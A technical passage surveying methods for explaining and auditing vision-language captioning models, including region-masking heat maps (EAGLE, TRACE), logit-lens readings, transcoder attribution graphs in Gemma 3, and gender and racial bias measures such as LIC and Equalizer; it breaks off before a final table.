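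Using 36 regions instead of 64 cuts the number of candidates by two thirds, to 666, which would save a lot of time. When Chen and colleagues made this change with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the insertion score fell only from 0.701 to 0.687 and the deletion score hardly changed. The map is coarser, though, because each region is larger.

PhaseWin, the method from Gu, Zhang and colleagues, uses the same regions but shortens the search. In each round, it scores all the remaining regions once, discards the weak ones and compares only the most promising few. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) describes an earlier version that kept over 95% of the greedy search's faithfulness with about 20% of the computation, on tasks such as object detection. The 2026 paper extends the tests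 to COCO captions by Qwen2.5-VL and again reports only a small loss of faithfulness.

### EAGLE's results on captions

Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on COCO photographs, asking each model for one factual sentence of at most 20 words. They compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM, which uses gradients, and with IGOS++, which uses gradients to search for a mask. The table shows the results for whole captions by LLaVA-1.5 7B. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

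| Method | Insertion | Deletion | GPU memory | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 37 GB | 15 |
| IGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 48 GB | 36 |
| EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 16 GB | 258 |

EAGLE is the most faithful by both measures and uses the least memory, but it takes about 17 times as long as LLaVA-CAM. At that speed, explaining five nouns in a caption separately would take over 20 minutes. EAGLE also led on the other three models Chen and colleagues tested, where an explanation took 7 to 13 minutes.

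If the tester fills the gaps in the same way for insertion and deletion, a random ranking of regions should give about equal areas for the two on average. LLaVA-CAM's areas on whole captions are 0.530 and 0.532, so its ranking looks no better than chance by this measure. That makes EAGLE's advantage over it less impressive.

EAGLE's search also optimises almost the same quantities that these tests measure, since its insight score corresponds to insertion and its necessity score to deletion. The effect is visible when the search uses only one of the two scores, as in these results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

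| Search uses | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Insight only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Each score gives nearly the full benefit on its matching test and much less on the other. Insertion and deletion do measure how the model responds to missing regions, so this doesn't make the ranking wrong. But a search over thousands of masked images can also select ones that do well on these tests because the model responds oddly to unfamiliar pictures.

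The pointing game is a more independent check because EAGLE's search doesn't use object labels. For words that name objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions, the highest point of EAGLE's map fell inside the object's outline 78% of the time, compared with 56% for IGOS++, 14% for TAM and 12% for LLaVA-CAM. If EAGLE mostly exploited quirks of masked images, its maps probably wouldn't land on the right object so often. The result shows plausibility rather than faithfulness, but it makes the good deletion scores easier to believe.

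Chen and colleagues call EAGLE a black-box method because it needs no gradients or internal values. But for each of thousands of altered images, it needs the probability of every token in a caption that the tester supplies. A captioning service that returns only a finished sentence doesn't provide those probabilities.

### Correcting errors by removing regions

Chen and colleagues also tested whether hiding a few regions would correct a model's errors about which objects are present. They used questions from RePOPE, a version of the POPE object test with corrected labels, and kept only those the model had answered wrongly. EAGLE then ranked the regions with the correct answer as its target. For example, if the model had wrongly said there was a snowboard, EAGLE's target was "No". The table shows how much of the image each method had to hide before LLaVA-1.5's answer changed.

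| Method | Average share of regions removed | Errors corrected by removing at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| TAM | 58.3% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA-CAM | 56.1% | 19.7% |
| IGOS++ | 47.7% | 37.5% |
| EAGLE | 8.4% | 77.5% |

Many of the regions that EAGLE found are plausible causes of the captioning errors. The model seems to have mistaken a reflective surface for a phone screen, circular patterns in the background for a bicycle, and a fork for a spoon. A heat map that identifies the misread object is useful to an auditor in these cases. It helps far less when a word came from the earlier text, because that word might stay probable whichever region the auditor hides.

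The correction rate is weaker evidence than these examples because the search is given the right answer and keeps looking for a mask that produces it. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly with a method called TRACE and corrected 96.0% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, each with a single mask. Finding such a mask nearly every time shows that the answers are easy to change, but not necessarily why the model gave them.

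The masks can also change how the model interprets the image. In one example from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL missed a truck until EAGLE hid some regions. It then identified the truck, but described it as partly behind "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

All of these corrections concern yes/no questions that name the object. In a caption, the model would have to leave the object out without being asked about it, and earlier words might still lead the model to mention it. The RePOPE results don't show whether hiding a few regions would be enough to prevent that.

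### Evidence that appears twice

Suppose a photograph shows a plate, two forks and a tablecloth, and the captioner has written "a plate of food with broccoli and a". As long as the plate is visible, the probability that the next word is "fork" is 0.90 if at least one fork is visible and 0.40 if neither is. Hiding either fork alone leaves the probability at 0.90, because the other fork is still visible. Someone who hid only one region at a time would therefore conclude that "fork" came from the caption so far.

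| Method | Score of each fork | Score of the tablecloth |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, compared with the average | 0.125 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0 |
| Showing one region at a time | 0.50 | 0 |

Shapley values divide the credit between the two forks. With ten forks, each would get only 0.05, which might be hard to see on a map, although the forks together matter just as much.

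EAGLE ranks both forks ahead of the tablecloth. The first fork it picks raises insight by 0.50, and the second raises necessity by 0.50, because the word becomes less probable only once both forks are gone. The heat map can still fail to distinguish the second fork from the tablecloth. The algorithm in the supplement makes each region darker than the one before it by the amount that the score changed. The second fork is therefore 0.50 darker than the first, and the tablecloth, which doesn't change the score, is as bright as the second fork, so the order of the regions is more reliable here than their brightness.

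The greedy search can also fail. Suppose the superpixels split each of the two forks into a handle and prongs, and the model produces the word "fork" only when both parts of the same fork are visible. Showing one part alone doesn't produce the word, and removing one part doesn't lose it, because the other fork is still complete. All four parts then score the same as the tablecloth in the first step, so the search is no more likely to start with one of them. Real models probably respond a little to half a fork, but TRACE was designed for this kind of problem. It draws random sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the best sets and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, so it can find parts that affect the output only in combination.

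### Showing one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* describes a method that avoids the problem of duplicates by showing regions instead of hiding them. The method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip on its own and prompts it for a yes or no on whether the strip contains a described object. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. An 8 by 8 map therefore takes 16 model runs, or about 0.4 seconds with Qwen3-VL-4B, whereas hiding one cell at a time takes 65 runs. The method needs only the probabilities for the first token of each answer, so it could be run on a closed model, GPT-6-sol.

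The maps made with strips agreed well with the model's own pointing. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B to point at a described object, these maps ranked the chosen cell above a random cell 82% of the time, compared with 65% for maps made by hiding one cell at a time. The advantage was smaller in the deletion test on questions about text in photographs. Greying out the top cells changed 53.4% of correct answers with the strip map and 48.8% with the single-cell map. On three other models, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. Duplicated evidence may be uncommon in such photographs, where a shop sign or label often appears only once.

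The method also helps detect invented objects. In the full POPE test, the model said "yes" 4,006 times and was wrong 223 times. The highest value on the map separated true from false claims with an AUC of 0.833. Greying out the marked cells changed 69.5% of the false claims and 41.0% of the true ones. If the grey cells cover a real object, "no" becomes the correct answer, so a change from "yes" to "no" doesn't by itself reveal an error. Greying out random cells, however, changed a much larger share of the false claims (11.2%) than of the true ones (1.4%).

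If an image has one fork at the top left and another at the bottom right, the map also wrongly highlights the cells at the top right and bottom left, because each shares a row with one fork and a column with the other. Very thin strips don't work, because the model can't recognise what they show.

The researchers tested the method on object descriptions and questions, not on captions. An auditor could ask about each noun in a caption, and would have reason to doubt that the object is there if every strip produced a weak response. But the model sees the strips without the earlier words of the caption, so the map shows where it recognises a fork when someone asks about one. If the photograph contains a fork, the map would look just as convincing even if the captioner wrote "fork" because the word often follows "broccoli and a".

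## What do the features inside a vision-language model show?

A heat map can show which part of an image a model used to produce a word, but not how the model represented that part. Suppose a captioner writes "fork" and the map highlights a spoon. The model may have represented the spoon as a fork, or it may have represented it correctly and written "fork" because the preceding text made that word likely. The map could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers try to interpret the vectors that the model computes while producing the word.

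### Reading image tokens as words

The logit lens, a method from research on text models, applies the output matrix, which scores every word in the vocabulary, to vectors from earlier layers. DEX-AR does this at the token where the model is writing. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used it on image tokens. For the vector *h* of an image token at any layer, they compute

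p(word) = softmax(*W* *h*)

where *W* is the output matrix. TAM, the method from Li and colleagues, also scores image tokens against a word, but only at the end of the network and without the softmax. Suppose the token on the spoon has a score of 6 for "spoon", 4 for "fork" and 0 for "plate". A map of the raw scores for "fork" would be bright there. With only these three words in the vocabulary, the softmax gives "spoon" a probability of 0.88 and "fork" 0.12, which suggests that the model represents the object as a spoon.

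Jiang and colleagues define a model's internal confidence in an object as the highest probability of its name over all image tokens and layers. They had InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, describe 5,000 COCO photographs, then checked whether internal confidence was higher for real objects in the captions than for invented ones. As a baseline, they used the probability the model gave the object's name when writing it. The table shows the AUC for both, where 0.5 is chance. For the last two models in the table, they used only 500 images.

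| Model | Internal confidence | Probability of the written word |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Cambrian-1 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

For the first two models, the probability of the written word was nearly useless, which makes sense if earlier words can make an absent object's name likely. Internal confidence did better for every model. (LRP's 0.602 came from a different task, so the numbers aren't comparable.)

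A low reading can be wrong because the model uses a different word. Jiang and colleagues suspect that "person" often scores low because the patches read as "skier", "doctor" or "girl" instead. A high reading can also mislead, because internal confidence is the maximum over every image token and language layer. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens and 32 layers, which gives 18,432 readings, and a single high one is enough. *GLSim* (2025) shows cases where the method gives an invented object high confidence in the wrong region. *GLSim* treats this as a fault in the detector, but the model may also have misrecognized what is in that region. If "fork" has a high reading exactly on the spoon, an auditor learns that the model may have mistaken the spoon for a fork, which the heat map couldn't show.

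### Removing an object from the image tokens

Reading a word from a vector doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Jiang and colleagues also edited the vectors. Their algorithm, ProjectAway, takes the vector *t* that the language model computes for an object's name and subtracts some of it from every image token *k* that points partly in the same direction:

*k*′ = *k* − α × (*k* · *t*) / (*t* · *t*) × *t*

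With *k* = (3, 4) and *t* = (1, 0), setting α to 1 gives (0, 4), which has nothing left in the direction of *t*. The setting for LLaVA was 3.5, which gives (−7.5, 4), so the edit goes past erasing the object and pushes the vector the opposite way.

The model then writes a new caption. When Jiang and colleagues targeted one object at a time, 86.0% of invented objects disappeared from LLaVA's captions, compared with 6.9% of real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%. They conclude that image tokens represent invented objects more weakly. Changing the image tokens can stop a model from writing a weakly supported word, but this doesn't show that those tokens caused the word, because an edit against a word might suppress it even if it came from the text.

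Editing out all the invented objects in an image at once removed 72.8% of them from LLaVA's captions. But the total number fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348, so the rewritten captions apparently introduced many new ones. This experiment used COCO's labels to choose which objects to edit out. A version that needs no labels edited out every object with an internal confidence below 0.1. It left 444 invented objects in 500 captions, compared with 583 for ordinary beam search.

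### Tokens that don't read as words

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such readings make sense in 15 vision-language models. GPT-5 judged each reading from the image, with one patch marked, and the top five words for that patch. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word matched something in the patch, something related to it or something elsewhere in the image. Even by this generous standard, the logit lens made only 24% of image tokens interpretable, averaged over models and layers. It did worst in the early layers, whose vectors differ most from those the output matrix normally takes as input.

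The paper's own method, LatentLens, reached 68%. It compares an image token with vectors the language model computed for words in about three million image captions, instead of using the output matrix, and returns the closest matches. For a patch of a church tower, one match was "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". A low score from the logit lens may therefore mean that the lens failed, not that the model lacks the information. LatentLens has its own bias, because it can only return words from descriptions of photographs.

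The logit lens can also return a prediction of the next word. On an image of printed text, Krojer and colleagues found that it produced "potato" for a token that LatentLens read as "couch". This is a problem for an auditor because the reading contains the kind of language prior it was supposed to help detect. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports a related problem in late layers, where many patches read as a comma, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a component common to text vectors, the same patches read as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

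Linking a reading to a place in the picture has better support. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that deleting the image tokens on and next to an object, about 33 on average, harmed LLaVA-1.5's ability to identify the object more than deleting 40 tokens chosen at random or by a gradient method. However, properties of the whole image, such as the number of objects, sometimes appeared in background tokens.

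### Evidence that a model has but doesn't use

A model can represent an object correctly and still describe it wrongly. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", using more than 6,000 photographs. Its method, VELens, applies the logit lens to the image tokens on the object and ranks the words. For a red light, the score is the share of other colours that rank below "red". A small classifier trained on labelled examples combines the scores from all layers, and a second classifier checks whether the model has located the object.

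This comparison with rival words worked much better than internal confidence. The best combination detected evidence of both the object and its attribute with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL. Internal confidence reached 0.80 and 0.78.

Veikherman and colleagues then found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the classifiers, they added noise to the objects, measured how often the evidence disappeared, and used this to calculate lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The bounds assume that the classifiers find no evidence at least as often when it is truly absent as when it is only noisy.

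A trained classifier may also extract information in a form that the rest of the network can't use. As a further test, the researchers increased the text tokens' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where VELens had found evidence and 12% of the others, so the diagnosis gives some indication of which errors the change can fix. But an auditor who reads "red" from the image tokens still has to trace that information forward through the network to learn whether the word "red" in the caption came from there.

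### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter version represents each token by 2,560 numbers, and a single number usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. Sparse methods rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much longer learned list. Each direction is called a feature. For an input vector *x*, a small network computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

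*ŷ* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and recent versions also keep only the *k* largest. The encoder matrix *W*enc detects each feature, and the decoder matrix *W*dec turns the active features back into an ordinary vector.

In a sparse autoencoder, *ŷ* has to reconstruct *x*, while in a transcoder it has to reconstruct MLP(*x*), the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) given *x*. The MLP is the part of each transformer block that transforms one token's vector at a time, after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. A sparse autoencoder's features therefore describe what a vector contains, while a transcoder's features describe what the MLP responds to and what it then adds.

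### The attribution graph

Transcoders make it possible to trace how one feature leads to another. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, replaced the MLPs in all 34 language layers of Gemma 3 4B with transcoders. For a given image and text, they drew an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely next words. The edge from a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

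edge(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *d*ₛᵀ *J* *e*ₜ

Here *a*ₛ is how active *s* is, *d*ₛ is the direction that *s* adds to its token's vector, and *e*ₜ is the direction that *t* detects. The matrix *J* describes how information travels from where *s* writes to where *t* reads, including through attention. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the ReLU.

In this example with invented numbers, a feature for Mars detects the direction (0.8, 0.6) and has only two inputs. The first is an image feature for a reddish planet, which has an activation of 4 and writes (1, 0). Attention passes on half of this, so the edge to the Mars feature is 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. The second is a text feature for the word "planet", which has an activation of 2 and writes (0, 1) at the same token as the Mars feature, so its edge is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The edges add up to an activation of 2.8 for the Mars feature. If each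 unit of activation adds 1.5 to the score for the word "Mars", the feature adds 4.2, of which 2.4 comes from the image and 1.8 from the text.

The factor of 0.5 comes from attention, which the graph treats as fixed, as LRP and VTRACE do. If the word "planet" led the model to attend to that part of the image, the graph therefore gives it no credit for doing so. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), whose software builds similar graphs for text models, describes this as an important problem to solve next.

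### Following "Mars" through the network

Yang and colleagues gave Gemma a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". In the graph they traced for the next word, the path begins at the image tokens, which activate a feature that responds to planets in general, and that feature feeds into more specific visual features. Features that respond both to how something looks and to the words for it appear only from about layer 20. One of these, for Mars, contributes most to the score for "Mars".

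The graph also includes features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. These features show which other ideas the picture activates. In a long caption, such associations might lead the model to mention objects that aren't there, but the researchers didn't test this.

To check the path, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found using a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth. This is stronger evidence than reading a word from a vector, because changing the features changed the output. But the text had already supplied "planet", which left few likely answers. They made the change in the version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and judged the results by inspecting examples.

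The sea otter example is closer to ordinary captioning because Gemma writes the name as two tokens. For a picture of a sea otter, it gave the first token, "sea", a probability above 90%. When the researchers traced the second token, they found a feature for sea lions. This feature was already active before "sea" was in the text, so the animal's appearance had probably activated it. Another feature responded to pictures of animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs. A heat map for "otter" would probably mark the animal regardless of which of these features mattered most.

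### What the experts decide

The computer produces a graph of numbered features. People then have to work out what each feature means and simplify the graph so others can follow it. Yang and colleagues' graphs usually have fewer than 2,000 features after pruning. For each feature, an expert looks at the images and texts that activate it most and writes down what they seem to have in common. The expert then groups features that appear to do the same job and adds up the edges between groups, which gives a simpler graph called a circuit.

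For features on image tokens, the experts also used attention rollout in the vision encoder to see which part of the picture a token represents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region. They also found features easier to name after adding 30 sea otter pictures to the collection they were checking. The added pictures could bias the names, because a feature that responds to wet fur would look like a sea otter feature if most of the wet fur in the collection belonged to sea otters.

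A feature's short name can leave out much of what the feature responds to. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained their own transcoders on the same Gemma model, with 40,960 features in each layer. Of these, only 4 responded to just one token across 10,000 Flickr30K samples. About half responded to between 21 and 100 different tokens, and 45 responded to all 2,413. Responding to several tokens isn't necessarily a problem, since a feature for dogs should respond to both "dog" and "puppy". But an auditor shouldn't assume that a feature named "dog" responds only to dogs.

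### Six fingers

Yang and colleagues also traced an error. They gave Gemma a picture of a hand with six fingers and the text "The number of fingers in the image is", and the model answered 5. The graph contained a direct path from the image tokens to the answer through a feature that combines the look of a hand with the number five. They found no feature for six, and "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 and 1.

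A heat map would probably be bright on the hand whether the model had counted the fingers or only recognised a hand. The circuit suggests that it recognised a hand and answered five without counting the fingers. This resembles an annotation habit, in which a network links an object's appearance directly to a usual word. Hiding the hand would probably change the answer, so a test of the image's direct effect could wrongly suggest that the model had counted.

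The missing feature for six is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues think the encoder may not have represented the sixth finger clearly, or the language model may have ignored it. The transcoders may also have failed to learn such a feature, or the experts may not have recognised it.

### Removing the patches that features mark

Damianos and colleagues used features to make heat maps for words in Flickr30K captions. For each image patch, they multiplied each active feature's value by how much its direction would raise the word's score, then combined the results over all features and layers. They then removed the 1, 5 or 10 patches with the highest combined values and measured how the word's probability changed.

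The researchers made the maps with both transcoders and sparse autoencoders. Removing the patches chosen by transcoders lowered the probability more than removing those chosen by sparse autoencoders, and the transcoder patches looked more relevant to the word. But the paper reports this only through examples, without averages or a comparison with random patches.

The two kinds of map may also be nearly identical. If the scores for a patch are added up, the total depends on the reconstructed output of the MLPs, not on how a method divides that output into features. Both methods reconstruct the same output and leave about 5% of its variance unexplained. Differences between the maps would then come from reconstruction errors and constant terms, and these are a weak basis for preferring one method.

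As a control, the researchers paired photographs with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches hardly changed the answer's probability, but removing any patches should have little effect when the model doesn't need the image. The more informative result is that the graphs contained few connections between the image and the answer, so the method didn't produce a false visual explanation. A harder control for captioning would use words such as "fork" after "broccoli and a", where the text already makes the word likely but the image could also support it.

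### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

Damianos and colleagues also tested whether the graphs for right and wrong answers differ, without looking at what the features mean. They used 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a test set for visual hallucination. GPT-5 had labelled 50 of the answers correct and 100 hallucinated. The researchers summarised each answer's graph with five measures.

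| Measure | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes along a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Average number of layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Average distance between tokens on a path | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activity (higher means more evenly spread) | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of activity in the strongest feature | 0.050 | 0.053 |

The last three differences are statistically significant but small. A classifier using all five measures reached an AUC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct and hallucinated answers that the classifier recognises, so guessing should score 0.50. In this test, random guessing scored 0.55 on both metrics by chance, as can happen with only 150 answers. The standard error of the AUC is about 0.04.

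The most useful measure, the distance between tokens, may partly reflect the length of the questions and answers. Damianos and colleagues call the results preliminary and don't claim to compete with detectors that read the output. HaloQuest tests answers to questions, not free captions, and the labels apply to whole answers, so the result is little evidence of whether a graph could identify the one invented object in an otherwise correct paragraph.

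### How close the graph is to the model

Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace. Yang and colleagues add the difference, MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*, to the graph as an error node. This keeps the sums correct, but nobody can interpret an error node. If the information that decided between "fork" and "spoon" passed through one, the named part of the circuit could look complete even though it lacked that information.

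The size of the error varies. Damianos and colleagues' transcoders left an average of 4.9% of the variance unexplained per layer on Gemma. Draye and colleagues used a different kind, cross-layer transcoders, which left about 20–30% unexplained on two small text models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to several later layers, so the graph needs fewer near-copies of the same feature. Yang and colleagues often found such copies among their visual features and think cross-layer transcoders might help, but training them takes far more memory and computation.

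Both studies of image circuits used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which is small by current standards, and neither shows that larger models work the same way. The analysis is also slow. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, to compute the graph for a simple question about an image. At that rate, graphs for every token of a 150-token caption would take about 50 hours. Finding the images and texts that activate the features of a single graph took another 20 GPU hours, before any expert began naming them. An auditor could realistically do this for only a few suspicious words.

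## What can an auditor learn from captions alone?

Many auditors receive only finished captions, without the word probabilities that EAGLE needs or access to the network's internals. They can still choose which pictures to send and what to ask about each one. Sending thousands of photographs can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single caption.

### Gender words that come from the scene

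A photograph of a snowboarder in goggles and a thick jacket may show nothing about the person's gender. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) observed that people who captioned COCO photographs sometimes wrote "man" anyway. A captioning network trained on such sentences can learn to infer gender from the snowboard.

The researchers took the captioner built by Vinyals and colleagues and trained it further on COCO photographs whose human captions mention a man or a woman but not both. About three quarters of these photographs show men. The researchers then compared this captioner with Equalizer, their own version of it.

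| Captioner | Person shown | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | woman | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Ordinary | man | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equalizer | woman | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Equalizer | man | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

The ordinary captioner got the gender wrong eight times as often for women as for men. Its overall error rate of 12.8% understates its errors on women because most of the test photographs show men. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the rate was 19.3%. Training on equal numbers lowered that only to 18.3%, perhaps because some scenes, such as those with umbrellas, still showed one gender more often than the other.

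Equalizer adds two terms to the training loss. For the first, Burns and colleagues cover the people in a training photograph with its average colour. At the place where the human caption says "man" or "woman", the term is

|p("woman" | covered image, earlier words) − p("man" | covered image, earlier words)|

This is zero when the network has no preference. The second term uses the original photograph. It is p("man") / p("woman") if the photograph shows a woman, and the reverse if it shows a man. With probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person", a photograph of a woman gives 0.4. Moving half of each gendered probability to "person" leaves the ratio at 0.4, so this term doesn't penalise the network for staying neutral.

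Equalizer's error rate was 7.0% on the original test set and 8.1% on the balanced one. Part of the improvement comes from its use of gender-neutral words, which don't count as errors. It also named the right gender more often for women, but for men it did so less often and made slightly more errors.

A captioning model can correctly output "man" because of a snowboard in the image rather than the person's appearance. Burns and colleagues tested for this by hiding one square of the image at a time and measuring the effect on the word's probability. In photographs of men, the square with the largest effect was on the person 40% of the time for the ordinary captioner and 51% for Equalizer, compared with about 18% by chance. This test requires word probabilities, but an auditor without them can cover the people in the images and count the gendered words in the new captions. With people covered,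 Equalizer's captions still mentioned men about twice as often as women, and the ratio was at least 2.9 for every other version the researchers tested. A covered person's outline remains visible, so some of these words may still reflect the person's shape.

### How a leakage measure works

Gender bias can also affect the words in a caption that don't state a person's gender. Suppose we delete "man", "woman" and other gendered words from a set of captions and train a classifier to guess the person's gender from what is left. If half the photographs show women and the classifier guesses right more than half the time, the captions leak gender. To measure how much a captioning model amplifies this leakage, we subtract the classifier's accuracy on human captions from its accuracy on machine captions.

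*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) also takes into account how confident the classifier is. A correct guess scores the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess scores zero. The paper's measure, LIC, is the average score for the machine captions minus the average for the human captions. In this invented example, "[…]" marks a deleted word, and a confidence below 0.5 means the classifier guessed the wrong gender.

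| Person | Human caption | Confidence in the true gender | Machine caption | Confidence in the true gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | a […] waits in the rain | 0.55 | a […] holding an umbrella | 0.80 |
| woman | a […] works on a bench | 0.45 | a […] with a laptop | 0.40 |
| man | a […] makes dinner | 0.40 | a […] in a kitchen | 0.30 |
| man | a […] beside a motorcycle | 0.65 | a […] riding a motorcycle | 0.90 |

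The human captions score (0.55 + 0 + 0 + 0.65)/4 = 0.30, and the machine captions score (0.80 + 0 + 0 + 0.90)/4 = 0.425. LIC is the difference, 0.125, or 12.5 on the scale that Hirota and colleagues use. Accuracy is two out of four for both sets, so plain leakage would be zero. A classifier that learned nothing would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so it would score 25 on the same scale.

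People use a richer vocabulary than captioners, which could give the classifier extra clues. Hirota and colleagues therefore blanked out every word that the captioner never uses before scoring the human captions. They tested nine captioners on COCO, training a new classifier for each set of captions. The second LIC column below gives the results for a classifier built on BERT, a language model pretrained on other text.

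| Captioner | Wrong gender | LIC | LIC with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 14.3% | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 7.3% | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Att2In | 4.1% | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| OSCAR | 1.4% | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Show and Tell, trained further on men and women | 12.9% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with Equalizer | 7.7% | 11.8 | 7.3 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that all nine captioners amplify gender bias. But with BERT as the text encoder, the two oldest score near zero, and repeated runs of the classifier varied by one or two points. The result for Equalizer is better supported, because it had the highest LIC with every encoder they tried. Equalizer names gender more accurately, but the other words in its captions fit gender stereotypes more closely.

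An accurate caption can also leak gender, for example by mentioning a dress that the person is wearing. OSCAR, the best captioner of the nine, made the fewest gender errors but had the second-highest LIC. The comparison with human captions accounts for such details only if people mention them about as often as captioners do.

Hirota and colleagues hid parts of the photographs to find where the leakage comes from. OSCAR's captions scored 48.5 on the full images, 46.2 without the object most associated with gender, 39.7 without the people and 39.0 without either. They conclude that the language model is a major source of bias. But the rest of the scene was still visible, and a baseball field can suggest a man even when the bat and player are hidden. The score of 39.0 is also close to the human captions' 39.3.

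*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) argues that LIC can't locate the source of amplification, and proposes a directional measure instead. Direction matters because a captioner could write "woman" after detecting an umbrella, or "umbrella" after writing "woman", and these faults need different fixes.

### Bias tests for vision-language models

Equalizer's neutral words raise a question that also applies to current models: when should a caption mention gender at all? *BioPro* (2025) tests methods for reducing bias in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT on 3,410 COCO photographs in which a person's gender is unclear and 10,780 in which it is clear. If *N* is the share of captions with a gendered word in the unclear cases, *E* is the share in the clear cases and *E*₀ is the original model's share in the clear cases, the composite bias rate is

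√(*N*² + (*E* − *E*₀)²)

A model that guesses gender in 30% of the unclear cases, and otherwise behaves like the original, scores 0.30. If the original model used gendered words in 90% of the clear cases, a model that never uses them scores 0.90. The measure therefore penalizes a captioner that masks bias by leaving out gendered words. It doesn't measure whether the gendered words are correct.

Other tests measure the tone of descriptions. In the VisBias test, described in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026), models describe 700 real photographs of people in seven occupations. The test compares descriptions of men with descriptions of women by how often they use stereotyped words and how positive they sound.

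*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a larger audit of this kind, using machine-written captions of people in a big collection of web images. The share of captions with a crime-related word was nearly three times as high for men as for women. But such words were rare, and some were harmless, such as those that appeared as text in the image. The paper concludes that the captions are safe overall, and that bias in the data is hard to separate from bias in the model.

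Hirota and colleagues could measure bias amplification because COCO's human captions are public. An auditor of a closed model who lacks the training captions can show that the model's captions leak gender, but not whether the model has made its data's bias worse.

A group pattern also cannot explain a single caption. If a captioner writes "man" for a woman on a motorcycle, its error rate may show that such mistakes are common, but the motorcycle, the helmet or the words before "man" could have caused this one. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the outputs for only the tested cases.

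### Similar photographs of different people

Different groups of people also appear in different kinds of photographs. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had workers label the apparent skin colour and gender of 28,315 people in COCO photographs. Images of lighter-skinned people were 9.2 times as common as images of darker-skinned people, and more often showed indoor objects such as sinks and potted plants. Four of six captioners scored between 1.9 and 3.2 points higher on CIDEr for images of lighter-skinned people, but SPICE scores showed no clear difference. Both results could reflect the scenes as well as the people.

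Zhao and colleagues therefore covered the people and paired each photograph from the darker group with a similar one from the lighter group. They kept the closest 40% of pairs, 876 images in all. With the people covered, an image classifier could no longer tell the two groups apart. The researchers then captioned the uncovered photographs and trained text classifiers to guess the group from the captions. The table shows the text classifiers' AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

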